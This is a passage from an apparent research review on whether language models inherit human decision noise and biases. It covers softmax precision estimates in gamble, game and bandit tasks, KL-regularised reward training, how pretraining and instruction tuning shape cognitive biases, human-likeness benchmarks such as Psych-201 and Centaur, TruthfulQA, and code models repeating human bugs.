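| 1.5 | 52.2 | 35.5 to 80.3 | 56 |

These numbers are large partly because Helzner's utilities run only from 0 to 1. If one gamble's utility is 0.02 higher than another's, the odds of choosing it are about 9 to 1 at τ = 0 and 3 to 1 at τ = 1.5.

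The prediction holds fairly well at higher temperatures but fails at low ones, where the estimate levels off at around 110. Helzner's prior made values as high as 280 very unlikely. A model sampled at τ = 0 can also depart from the fitted utilities without being random. For instance, each problem appeared in three orders, so any effect of order on the answers would count as noise that lowering the temperature cannot remove.

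For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Helzner detected no trend in either task. In the insurance task, the estimates were 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55 as temperature (τ) rose from 0 to 1. The study could have missed an effect, because in that task it could reliably detect only slopes of about 36 per unit of temperature or steeper, and even GPT-4o's slope was only about 25.

Each model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble, then used these assessments to choose. Both steps ran at the same temperature, so temperature affected the assessments as well as the final choice. Helzner therefore treats the estimates as properties of the whole procedure and warns against ranking the two models by rationality. The study had no human participants, so the estimates cannot show whether either model was as noisy as a person.

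### Games in which the utilities were wrong

An estimate of β can be misleading even when the temperature is fixed and known. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models exchanged messages before each of 15 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Counting only genuine responses, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% on average throughout the game. Yet six models had an estimated β of 0, with upper limits of 0.002 or less, which taken literally means that they chose at random.

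Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated utilities with a fixed formula that combined the immediate payoff with a small allowance for future rounds. Under this formula, the models' actual choices had, on average, no higher utility than the alternatives. They did not allow β to be negative, so the best fit was zero. A model that consistently chooses options the formula undervalues therefore gets the same β as one that chooses at random.

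They also tested a bluffing game. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points, while a player caught bluffing loses 4 and the challenger gains 4. The estimated β ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. But these estimates used a utility formula from an earlier description of the game with different payoffs. That formula rewarded players for the number they claimed, which the actual game did not do.

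A much simpler model, which assumes that each language model bluffs at its own fixed rate, predicted new choices at least as well as every softmax model tested. GPT-4o-mini had the highest β but bluffed least often. The fitted softmax curves therefore provide little evidence that the language models were weighing payoffs with some noise.

The bluffing rate also depended on how the instructions described the game. When GPT-4o-mini played against itself, it bluffed on 8% of its low numbers under the original instructions, but on 65% to 67% after Pechon-Elkins and Chun rewrote them. Claude Haiku's rate stayed at about 59%. The new versions dropped the word "bluff" and displayed the allowed claims more prominently, and either change could have caused the difference. Precision measured with one set of instructions may therefore not carry over to another.

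Pechon-Elkins and Chun found some of these problems while correcting their own earlier paper, which had reported a β of 1.10 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, in the prisoner's dilemma. In 78% of the model's turns, a limit of 1,024 tokens had cut it off before it could answer, and the program had recorded the blank as a decision to defect. The estimate therefore mostly reflected how the program recorded blanks. They withdrew it, along with the earlier paper's comparisons between the models' precision and people's.

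### When ambiguous evidence becomes a fixed habit

In a two-armed bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options and learns from the rewards. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y, with 100 choices in each run and 200 runs per condition. In one version, each planet had a 25% chance of gold on every visit.

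In an earlier experiment, people chose the first of two options 49% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between individuals. DeepSeek's average in one condition was similar, at 50%, but only because runs that chose one option almost every time balanced runs that did the same with the other. Its standard deviation between runs was 45 points, close to the maximum of 50, which would occur if half the runs chose only the first option and half chose only the second. Tossing a fair coin for each choice would produce a standard deviation of just 5 points.

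The models almost always started with Planet X. If it paid off early, they tended to stay there, although a few wins are poor evidence that one planet is better. At τ = 0, in 90% to 97% of runs, the models chose the same planet at least four times in five. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses.

When one planet had a 75% chance of gold and the other 25%, this habit barely reduced how much gold the models found. At τ = 0 they chose the better planet at least 95% of the time. GPT-4.1 found gold about 73 times per run and Gemini about 74, compared with the 75 expected from always choosing the better planet.

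Wang and colleagues fitted a model that combines softmax choice with a simple rule for learning from rewards. After each visit, the estimated value V of the chosen planet moves a fraction A of the way towards the reward r:

V_new = V_old + A(r − V_old)

The player then chooses between the planets by softmax, using these values as utilities. When the planets were equally good, A was between 0.09 and 0.22, so the values changed slowly. The estimated β was above 4.99 in every condition, and Wang and colleagues had set its upper limit at 5.

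They take this as a sign that the models choose almost deterministically. They later concede that their fitted model may be wrong, and their own results suggest it is. If a reward counts as 1, a planet that gives one a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25, while a planet never visited stays at 0. With β = 5, a softmax player would choose the familiar planet only 78% of the time. Staying 97% of the time would require a β of about 14. A habit of repeating the last choice regardless of its value, which β does not measure, would also explain the data.

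Two of the four sampling settings also removed most of the randomness by design. One used a temperature of 0. The other used a temperature of 1 but sampled only from the most likely tokens that together reached 50% probability. With only two possible answers, the likelier one reaches 50% by itself, so it is always chosen. But the estimate stayed near the limit at a temperature of 1 without this restriction, so the settings cannot fully explain it.

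A high enough temperature can override the habit. At τ = 2, when one planet was better, Gemini's estimated β dropped to 0.93. The model switched after half its losses and found gold only about 50 times per run.

### A direct comparison with people

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five language models and 360 people the same instructions, with 120 people on each of three tasks. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly draw from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more at first but lose money over time, and the other two are better in the long run. All five language models scored higher than people and had higher estimated choice consistency, the fitted model's equivalent of β.

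The models also chose less evenly between the two good decks, which had the same long-run value. People drew about equally from each over the last ten rounds. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller but more frequent penalties. More noise alone would not make these models resemble people, because it would not make them value the two decks equally, as people did.

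Li and colleagues report that all the models had higher learning rates than people, whereas Wang and colleagues found low rates. The findings may be compatible because the two papers use "learning rate" differently. In Li and colleagues' learning rule, a high rate means relying more on accumulated past results, while in Wang and colleagues' planet task, a low rate means that each new result changes the estimate only slightly. In both cases, early experience continues to influence the player.

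The second task gave different results for precision. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hid a gold coin. All the models almost always chose the more common colour, while people often failed to, especially when the split was 6 to 4. Yet only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had higher estimated choice consistency than people, and the other three models were more variable by this measure.

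The size of the bets may explain some of this. People bet about a quarter of their points when the split was 6 to 4 and more when the odds were better, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% at every split. A model can be nearly perfect at choosing a colour but still vary in how much it bets, so a single number for its noise can be misleading.

Li and colleagues' study provides the best evidence here on whether models are as noisy as people, because people and models did the same tasks with the same instructions. The models were more consistent than people in seven of the ten comparisons. This result applies only to the sampling settings used, and the other three comparisons show that it also depends on the task.

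### A softmax curve that does not come from people

Huang and colleagues call the softmax rule for human choice and the softmax in a language model structurally identical. The formulas do have the same form, but any set of positive probabilities can be written as a softmax by using their logarithms as the logits. A program that forecasts the weather can use the same final step. The argument depends on their stated assumption that the model's logits are proportional to expected utility.

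Training can make that assumption true without any noisy people to imitate. In reinforcement learning, developers often reward a model for good answers but penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Let p_i be the probability that the earlier model, called the reference, gives to option i. Let q_i be the new probability, r_i the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

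J(q) = Σ q_i r_i − λ Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the reference. To find the best q, define

q*_i = p_i exp(r_i/λ) / Z

where Z = Σ p_j exp(r_j/λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r_i = λ ln(q*_i/p_i) + λ ln Z, and substituting this into J gives

J(q) = λ ln Z − λ Σ q_i ln(q_i/q*_i)

The first term does not depend on q. The remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise. So the unique optimum is q*, the reference multiplied by an exponential of the reward.

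Suppose the reference is the earlier chooser with β = 1, who cycles on 66.5% of trips, takes a taxi on 24.5% and walks on 9.0%. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the three weights are 0.665 × e² ≈ 4.91, 0.245 × e ≈ 0.67 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum gives 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, the same probabilities as for a chooser with β = 2. In general, when the rewards equal the utilities, this training raises β by 1/λ.

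The reference need not have learned anything from people. If it chooses each option a third of the time, then with the same rewards and λ = 1, the optimal policy chooses the three options 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time. This system has the same β as the person in the example, but its noise comes from a penalty whose strength the developer chose. Real training may not reach the optimum, and the rewards may come from human ratings, but this case shows that a softmax curve is not evidence of imitation.

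Reward training and a lower sampling temperature also affect bias differently. For the demonstrator who overvalued the taxi by 1.5, sampling her imitator at τ = 0.5 raised the taxi's share from 59.2% to 72.7%. Training that imitator with the true rewards and λ = 1 would instead lower the taxi's share from 59.2% to 37.3% and raise cycling's from 35.9% to 61.5%, because the rewards add information about which option is better.

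### Fit, match and inheritance

The claim that a model chooses with human-like noise may mean that a softmax curve fits its choices, that its precision equals people's, or that it acquired that precision from people. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To test the first, researchers need to measure utilities independently of the choices and consider simpler explanations, such as a fixed rate of bluffing or a habit of repeating the last choice. To test the second, they need to give people and models the same problems and justify the sampling temperature, since changing it can create or destroy a match.

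Testing the third claim requires varying the people whose choices the model is trained on. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the choices of careful people and another on the choices of careless people, keep everything else the same, and check whether the copies differ in β. Maia-2 comes close to this in chess, because it predicts different mistakes for players of different ratings. None of the language-model studies above varied the training data, and they all used post-trained models, whose choices may have become more deterministic because of post-training itself.

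An imitator of a crowd whose members differ in β should also show a β that varies with the difference in utility between the options, because a mixture of softmax choosers does not follow a single softmax curve. If half the demonstrators have β = 0.5 and half have β = 5, fitting β to their imitator's choices gives 1.44 when two options differ in utility by 1, but only 0.77 when they differ by 3. A model whose choices fitted the same β at every difference would therefore look less like an imitator of that crowd.

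## Which stage of training produces the biases

A finished assistant could have picked up a bias from its pretraining text, from the example answers people wrote for it, or from the ratings people gave its answers. Chance may also matter, because each training run uses a random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples. Some biases may not come from people at all, if the task leads any learner into the same error. To separate these sources, researchers have to compare models whose training differs in a known way.

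### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training in which a model learns from requests paired with suitable answers. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared three base models with later versions trained to follow instructions, testing them for three biases.

The certainty effect is a tendency to overvalue guaranteed outcomes. Given a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a guaranteed $3,000, people tend to take the $3,000. If both probabilities are divided by four, the choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and people tend to prefer the $4,000. Someone who maximised expected utility would make the same choice both times.

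Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, people accept the argument that roses are flowers because flowers need water and roses need water. The flaw is easier to see when made-up words replace "roses" and "flowers". The decoy effect occurs when adding an option that nobody should want changes the choice between two others. For example, the better of two phones looks more attractive when a third phone is added that is worse and more expensive than it.

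The bias score is the difference in how often the model picks the target option between matched prompts with and without the biasing element. For belief bias, the score is how much more often the model judges an argument correctly when common knowledge points to the right verdict than when the argument uses made-up words. The table gives the scores before and after tuning.

| Models | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy favouring the dearer product | Decoy favouring the cheaper product |
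|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 | −0.15 → −0.02 | −0.17 → 0.08 |
| T5 → Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.02 → −0.18 | −0.15 → 0.20 |
| Mistral → Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.24 | −0.05 → −0.03 |

Fourteen of the fifteen scores rose, although two of the increases were not statistically significant. The exception was Flan-T5's decoy score. Flan-T5 already chose the more expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly raise that share. The GPT results also suggest that human feedback strengthened the certainty effect. An intermediate version with only instruction tuning scored 0.24, while the version OpenAI also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback scored 0.67.

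A base model can score near zero on a bias test because it isn't responding to the question, so a low score doesn't show that the model was unbiased or that tuning introduced the bias. In the decoy test, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. The GPT models' belief bias rose along with their accuracy on the same logic problems, which fits the earlier finding that models make human-like errors only once they understand the question fairly well.

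The scoring method may also have contributed. Itzhak and colleagues read the tuned models' answers from the text they generated, but base models often replied with further questions, so for those they compared the probabilities of a fixed list of answers. They also showed the models a few unrelated choices first, such as between a white and a black shirt, to teach them the format. With these examples, the base version of Mistral went from 0.03 to 0.31 on the certainty effect, about the same as Mistral-Instruct without examples, so the base model apparently already had the tendency. But the other base models' scores stayed low, so unfamiliarity with the format cannot explain every increase.

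### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, by three of the same researchers, separates the effect of the base model from that of the instruction data. They chose two base models, T5 with 11 billion parameters and OLMo with 7 billion, because the developers' own tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. On valid arguments, belief bias had risen from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 but fallen from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. On invalid arguments, both models had become more biased. The certainty effect had risen from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 and fallen from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo.

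The two models had learned from different instruction data. T5's data, called Flan, covers over a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format, while OLMo's, called Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants. So either the data or the base models could explain the opposite shifts. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset separately, with three random seeds per combination, for a total of twelve models. They measured 32 biases in each model, including the 30 from Malberg and colleagues' test set. The table gives the average scores for three of the biases.

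| Base model | Instruction data | Belief, valid arguments | Framing | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 (its own) | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | Flan | −0.23 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| T5 | Flan (its own) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Swapping the data hardly changed the scores for belief bias and framing, which are among the clearest cases. Belief bias on valid arguments was negative in all six OLMo models and positive in all six T5 models. For other biases, changing only the random seed could reverse the result. Three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are.

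To compare whole patterns, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. Models were on average 12% further apart when they were built on different base models than when they shared one, but only 4% further apart when they were tuned on different instruction data. So the base model mattered more than the instruction data, as the researchers conclude. But they go too far in describing biases as mainly shaped by pretraining, since models that shared a base model were still nearly as far apart as models that didn't.

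The method probably also favoured pretraining as the source of the biases. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter tuning will tend to leave more of the base model's behaviour in place. T5 tuned on Flan in this way had a belief bias of 0.10 on valid arguments, compared with 0.50 for the developers' fully tuned version. The researchers found the same grouping in six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which is some reassurance, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

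"Pretraining" here also includes more than the training text. T5 and OLMo differ in size and internal design as well as in the text they learned from, and any of these differences could explain their biases. The researchers did not change the pretraining text while keeping everything else the same, because training large models from scratch costs too much. Their experiment therefore shows that tuned models keep tendencies from their base model, but not that those tendencies came from biased writers.

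### Post-training makes predictions of people worse

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how human-like language models are across a much wider range of behaviour. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. Each transcript contains everything one participant read and did in a session. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key if the string is an English word and another if it isn't.

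A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to what the person did next. The model is penalised as in pretraining, so predicting a person's error counts as much as predicting a correct answer. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, had an average penalty of 1.557, equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of about 21%.

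Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, human-likeness fell by 0.11 after instruction tuning, 0.14 after reasoning training and 0.07 after training to process images. These effects are small, but the base model was more human-like in almost every comparison. They found that human-likeness fell in every type of experiment, and fell most in those on language and reasoning.

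The gap has also grown with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations the base models became better at predicting people, so at least in this family, the gap is widening because of something in how developers now post-train the models.

Post-training changes which response a model rates as most likely. In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that this response matched people's responses less often for post-trained models than for base models. Greater determinism, the simplest explanation for post-trained models' worse penalties, wouldn't cause this on its own, because it would leave the most likely response unchanged. It could still contribute to the worse penalties, since an overconfident model is penalised more even when it is right about which response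 is most common. The test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from determinism, but fitting a separate temperature to each model before comparing the penalties would help to measure it.

### Stronger bias with less human-likeness

These results and those of *Instructed to Bias*, in which tuning made models' biases more human, can both hold because a bias score and a prediction penalty measure different things. Suppose that 80% of people take the certain $3,000 in the first version of the certainty problem and 35% take the 25% chance of $3,000 in the second, giving a bias score of 0.45. A base model that gives each option 50% in both versions has a bias score of 0 and an average penalty of 0.69. A tuned model that chooses the $3,000 option with 99% probability in the first version and 1% in the second exaggerates the human bias, with a score of 0.98, and predicts people worse than the base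 model, with an average penalty of 1.27.

The kind of task also matters. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that shrinks with each round. The base model's probabilities correlated better with what people did in 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed the study's quality checks. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not change this pattern.

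The post-trained models did better than the base models when there was no history to consider. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In bargaining, the post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but the base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

Shapira and colleagues think that post-training moves models towards behaviour that raters approve of, such as cooperation and fairness. People's first moves often fit that description, but people retaliate after a bad offer, which raters would not recommend. In support of this idea, the post-trained models' predictions for single-round games were closer to the Nash equilibrium, which human choices also roughly followed. A less interesting possibility is that base models are better at picking up a particular player's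 habits from earlier rounds, because they spend all their training continuing documents. The same skill would help with Psych-201, where models read a participant's previous responses. Comparing the first and last responses of each session would partly test this explanation.

It is less clear why post-trained models predicted people better on lotteries when Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain. The results may differ because they used different measures. A correlation depends on whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices, and doesn't fall if all the probabilities are too extreme. The likelihood penalty increases when predictions are too extreme. A post-trained model could therefore rank lotteries more as people do and still have a worse penalty because it is overconfident.

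### Training a model on human choices

If models inherit the behaviour of the people they imitate, then training one on records of human choices should make it more human-like. The most direct test is Centaur, a language model that *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) presents as a step towards a single model of human behaviour across many domains. Its developers fine-tuned an existing language model, which means they trained a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. The examples came from Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, which covers about 60,000 participants.

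Binz and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Centaur, later tested it on tasks in Psych-201 that were not in its training data. Human-likeness rose by 0.28 on average, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true gain plausibly lies between about 0.1 and 0.5. This shows that further training need not reduce human-likeness, and that the effect depends on whose behaviour the model learns to reproduce.

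It is harder to say what Centaur learned from its participants. It might have learned their biases, or only how noisy people generally are, or the usual pattern of transcripts from psychology experiments. Researchers could distinguish these by fine-tuning two more copies of the base model on the same transcripts, one with each response replaced by the best available one and the other with the responses shuffled. If the human responses carry biases that transfer to new tasks, Centaur should predict people's responses better than both copies on new tasks where people err in a consistent direction.

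Published criticism has focused on the claim that Centaur is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this a category error, because Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism that produces it. The paper adds that the same method could model any data, including non-human data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a test of outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks like a person from one that doesn't think at all. It accuses Centaur's proponents of assuming, without argument, functionalism, which is roughly the view that a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of.

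*Not Even Wrong* anticipates the reply that predicting people accurately without such mechanisms is an achievement in itself. That is a fair defence of Centaur as a forecasting tool, but anyone who makes it accepts that the model doesn't explain why people choose as they do. Binz and colleagues make a more modest claim in their later work on Psych-201, where they define what they measure as similarity of behaviour.

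The question of inheritance is mostly about whether a model behaves as people do. If the method would fit any data, then a model trained on the choices of careless people should reproduce their carelessness, whether or not it thinks as they do. But the critics are right that similar outputs don't establish a shared cause, so the similarity may not hold when conditions change. Testing Centaur on new tasks only partly addresses this worry, because the new tasks are still psychology experiments.

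### Human-like distortions without human text

A model can also come to resemble people without being trained on anything they wrote. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained Arithmetic-GPT, a language model with 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of numbers and symbols, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The equations were the calculations a rational person would need to weigh a gamble's payoffs by their probabilities and to discount payments that arrive later.

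Zhu and colleagues then gave the trained model the equations for gambles and delayed payments that people had faced in experiments, and fitted a regression to predict people's choices from the model's internal states. For the largest set of gambles and the largest set of delayed payments, the table gives the share of the variation in choices that each method explained in problems left out of the fitting.

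| Basis of the prediction | Gambles | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers with corrupted answers | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, internal states | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| Small network trained on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

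Learning arithmetic clearly helped predict people's choices, and on gambles it helped at least as much as everything Llama 3 had learned from human text. But the predictions came from a regression fitted to human choices, which used 960 numbers per problem from Arithmetic-GPT's internal states. Even the untrained model's states explained a third of the variation in people's choices between gambles. On equations with realistic numbers, the trained model gave the correct expected value a probability of about 98% on average, so anyone who chose by its answers would choose almost perfectly. The model's success in predicting human choices therefore gives little support to Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that people's irrational choices might come mainly from errors in calculation.

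Better evidence for a resemblance comes from an analysis that made no use of human choices. Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's internal representation of each probability to a single number and plotted the results. The curve resembled the one psychologists use to describe how people distort probabilities:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, w(p) equals p, so probabilities are not distorted. The best fit to Arithmetic-GPT was γ = 0.58, compared with a classic estimate of 0.61 for people considering gains. With either value, a 10% chance is weighted as if it were about 19%. Arithmetic-GPT's representation of money was also 1.4 times as steep for losses as for gains, while the ratio for people is usually about 2.25.

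These distortions depended on the numbers in the training data. In the realistic data, probabilities near 0 and 1 were more common than those in the middle, as they are in English phrases about chance, and small sums were more common than large ones, as they are in British bank payments. Models trained on evenly spread numbers showed less human-like distortion. A plausible explanation is that a model with limited capacity represents common numbers more finely than rare ones, so it would treat the difference between 1% and 5% as larger than the difference between 48% and 52%.

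People may distort probabilities for the same reason, in which case the resemblance would come from learning in a similar environment. The training data reflected some human influence, since both distributions describe what people say and spend, but they contained no biased choices for the model to copy. A language model trained on ordinary text also encounters numbers in these proportions, so it could develop such distortions even if every writer had chosen rationally.

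### How the stages combine

Pretraining can leave a model with a tendency that later training strengthens, reshapes or hides. As a simple illustration, reward training at its optimum multiplies the model's earlier odds between two options by exp(difference in reward / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If one base model chooses a certain payment over a gamble 60% of the time, another does so 30% of the time, and λ is 1, then ratings that give the certain payment 1 more unit of reward raise those shares to 80% and 54%. Ratings that favour the gamble by the same amount lower them to 36% and 14%. The ratings determine whether the models become more or less cautious, but the first remains more cautious than the second. A difference between base models also persisted for framing in cross-tuning, where OLMo's scores stayed far above T5's on either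 set of instruction data.

This account doesn't explain every result. The untuned versions of OLMo and T5 both had almost no belief bias on valid arguments, but after tuning on the same instruction data, one had a negative score and the other a positive score. If tuning had simply added the same bias to both models, their scores would have moved in the same direction. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* proposes that base models have latent biases that show in their answers only after tuning. The base version of Mistral is a more direct example of a hidden tendency, since its certainty effect appeared after it was given a few examples about shirts.

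Post-training may also hide tendencies that remain inside the model. When Zhu and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to choose between gambles, its answers explained only 14% of the variation in people's choices, while its internal states explained 54% in problems left out of the fitting. The model was instruction-tuned, which may have made its answers less like people's without removing the information about human choices from its internal states. But the internal states of Arithmetic-GPT, which was trained without any human text, explained 58%, so a model can contain information about how people choose without having learned it from them.

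## Human mistakes reproduced in answers and code

Researchers can more easily trace a model's error to people when there is a record of someone making the same error. Popular misconceptions appear in print, but programmers leave a better record because they keep earlier versions of their code, where researchers can find both the original bug and its fix.

### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the text the model learned from. GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643) was a different kind of mistake. As models get better at predicting text, they should make fewer mistakes like this one but produce more imitative falsehoods, because they match what people write more closely.

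Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, answered only that you smash a mirror. A version with 6.7 billion parameters said it would shatter into a million pieces. The largest, with 175 billion, said you would have seven years of bad luck.

Most people who write about the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck probably don't believe it. But people who mention a broken mirror are often discussing bad luck, so the superstition can appear often in text even if few people believe it. A model trained on that text can therefore repeat a falsehood that most of the people who wrote about it would reject.

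In 2021, larger models were generally less truthful on these questions. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best result came from the largest GPT-3, which answered 58% of the questions truthfully when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A person with internet access scored 94%.

The design exaggerated this trend in two ways. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by dropping any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which would make that model look worse than smaller ones. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well by saying very little.

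Further checks by Lin and colleagues resolve most of this concern. GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to select questions, showed the same trend. Larger models also did worse on multiple-choice questions, where they could not give evasive answers. But when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. So the larger models' worse performance came mostly from the misconceptions, not the form of the questions.

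The finding is about models trained mainly to predict text. Lin and colleagues later added results for models with other kinds of training or tools, such as InstructGPT, which learned from human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These models did better, but still much worse than the person.

High scores from newer models are hard to interpret. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so they may be in a model's training data, as the classic psychology problems may be. The questions are also short and general, and Lin and colleagues caution that a good score doesn't show that a model would be truthful in a long article or a specialised field.

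### Comparing completions with the original bug

Copilot, GitHub's code-completion tool, originally ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, 2021) gave Copilot 89 programming tasks that invited security flaws and collected 1,689 programs. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) reports that about 40% of them were vulnerable. That rate alone doesn't show whether the flaws came from people. Later studies cut off real files just before a known human error and let a model continue.

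Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, did this with 16,899 Java bugs that programmers had fixed by changing a single statement. Asare and colleagues used 153 security vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, used 546 Java bugs. In one example, the program should read one path from p1 and another from p2, but the programmer had written p1 both times, and GPT-3.5 did the same.

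| Study | Model | Wrote the original bug | Wrote the fix | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse and colleagues | Codex, largest version | 26.3% | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| Jesse and colleagues | CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 25.4% | 19.5% | 55.1% |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot | 33.3% | 25.5% | 41.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 27.8% | 27.7% | 44.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9% | 13.9% | 74.2% |

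The Copilot figures include 24 completions that didn't exactly match the bug or the fix but were judged equivalent to one of them by experienced programmers. The other figures count only matching code. Guo and colleagues also counted near matches, but a line can closely resemble the bug without containing it, because a bug and its fix may differ by a single character. Their headline figure, that 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, depends on those near matches. It also doesn't follow from their results, which average 37% across the seven models.

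Larger models did better here, although they had done worse on TruthfulQA. As CodeGen grew from 350 million to 16 billion parameters, the number of bugs it produced per fix fell from 1.94 to 1.30. In code, a better model can often work out the correct line from the lines above it.

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, because it repeated only a third of the human vulnerabilities in their sample. The comparison is unfair to the humans because every case was chosen for containing a human mistake, which set the human error rate at 100%. They also didn't check for other vulnerabilities in the 41% of completions that matched neither the vulnerable code nor its fix.

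### Copied or made again

A model that writes the same bug as a person may not have copied it. Some places in a program are traps, where many programmers make mistakes, and these make up a far larger share of a sample of known bugs than of ordinary code. Suppose a program has 990 easy places, where 1% of programmers make a mistake, and 10 traps, where 60% do. On average, one programmer leaves about 10 bugs in the easy places and 6 in the traps. A second programmer who has never seen the first one's code would make mistakes in 1.6% of places overall but would repeat about 23% of the first programmer's bugs, which is close to several of the rates in the table.

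None of these studies had a second group of programmers continue the same files, so we can't tell how much of the repetition goes beyond what independent programmers would produce.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o recalled particular bugs. Guo and colleagues repeated their test on faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. GPT-4o's exact reproduction of bugs fell from 27.8% to 6.2%, and of fixes from 27.7% to 11.2%. The rates for Gemma-7B, a much smaller model, rose from 3.3% to 5.9% for bugs and from 6.2% to 7.6% for fixes, which suggests that the newer programs were not simply harder to match. GPT-4o had most likely memorised much of the older, well-known code. Guo and colleagues emphasise that bugs and correct completions remained roughly balanced on the newer programs, but that is true only if near matches count.

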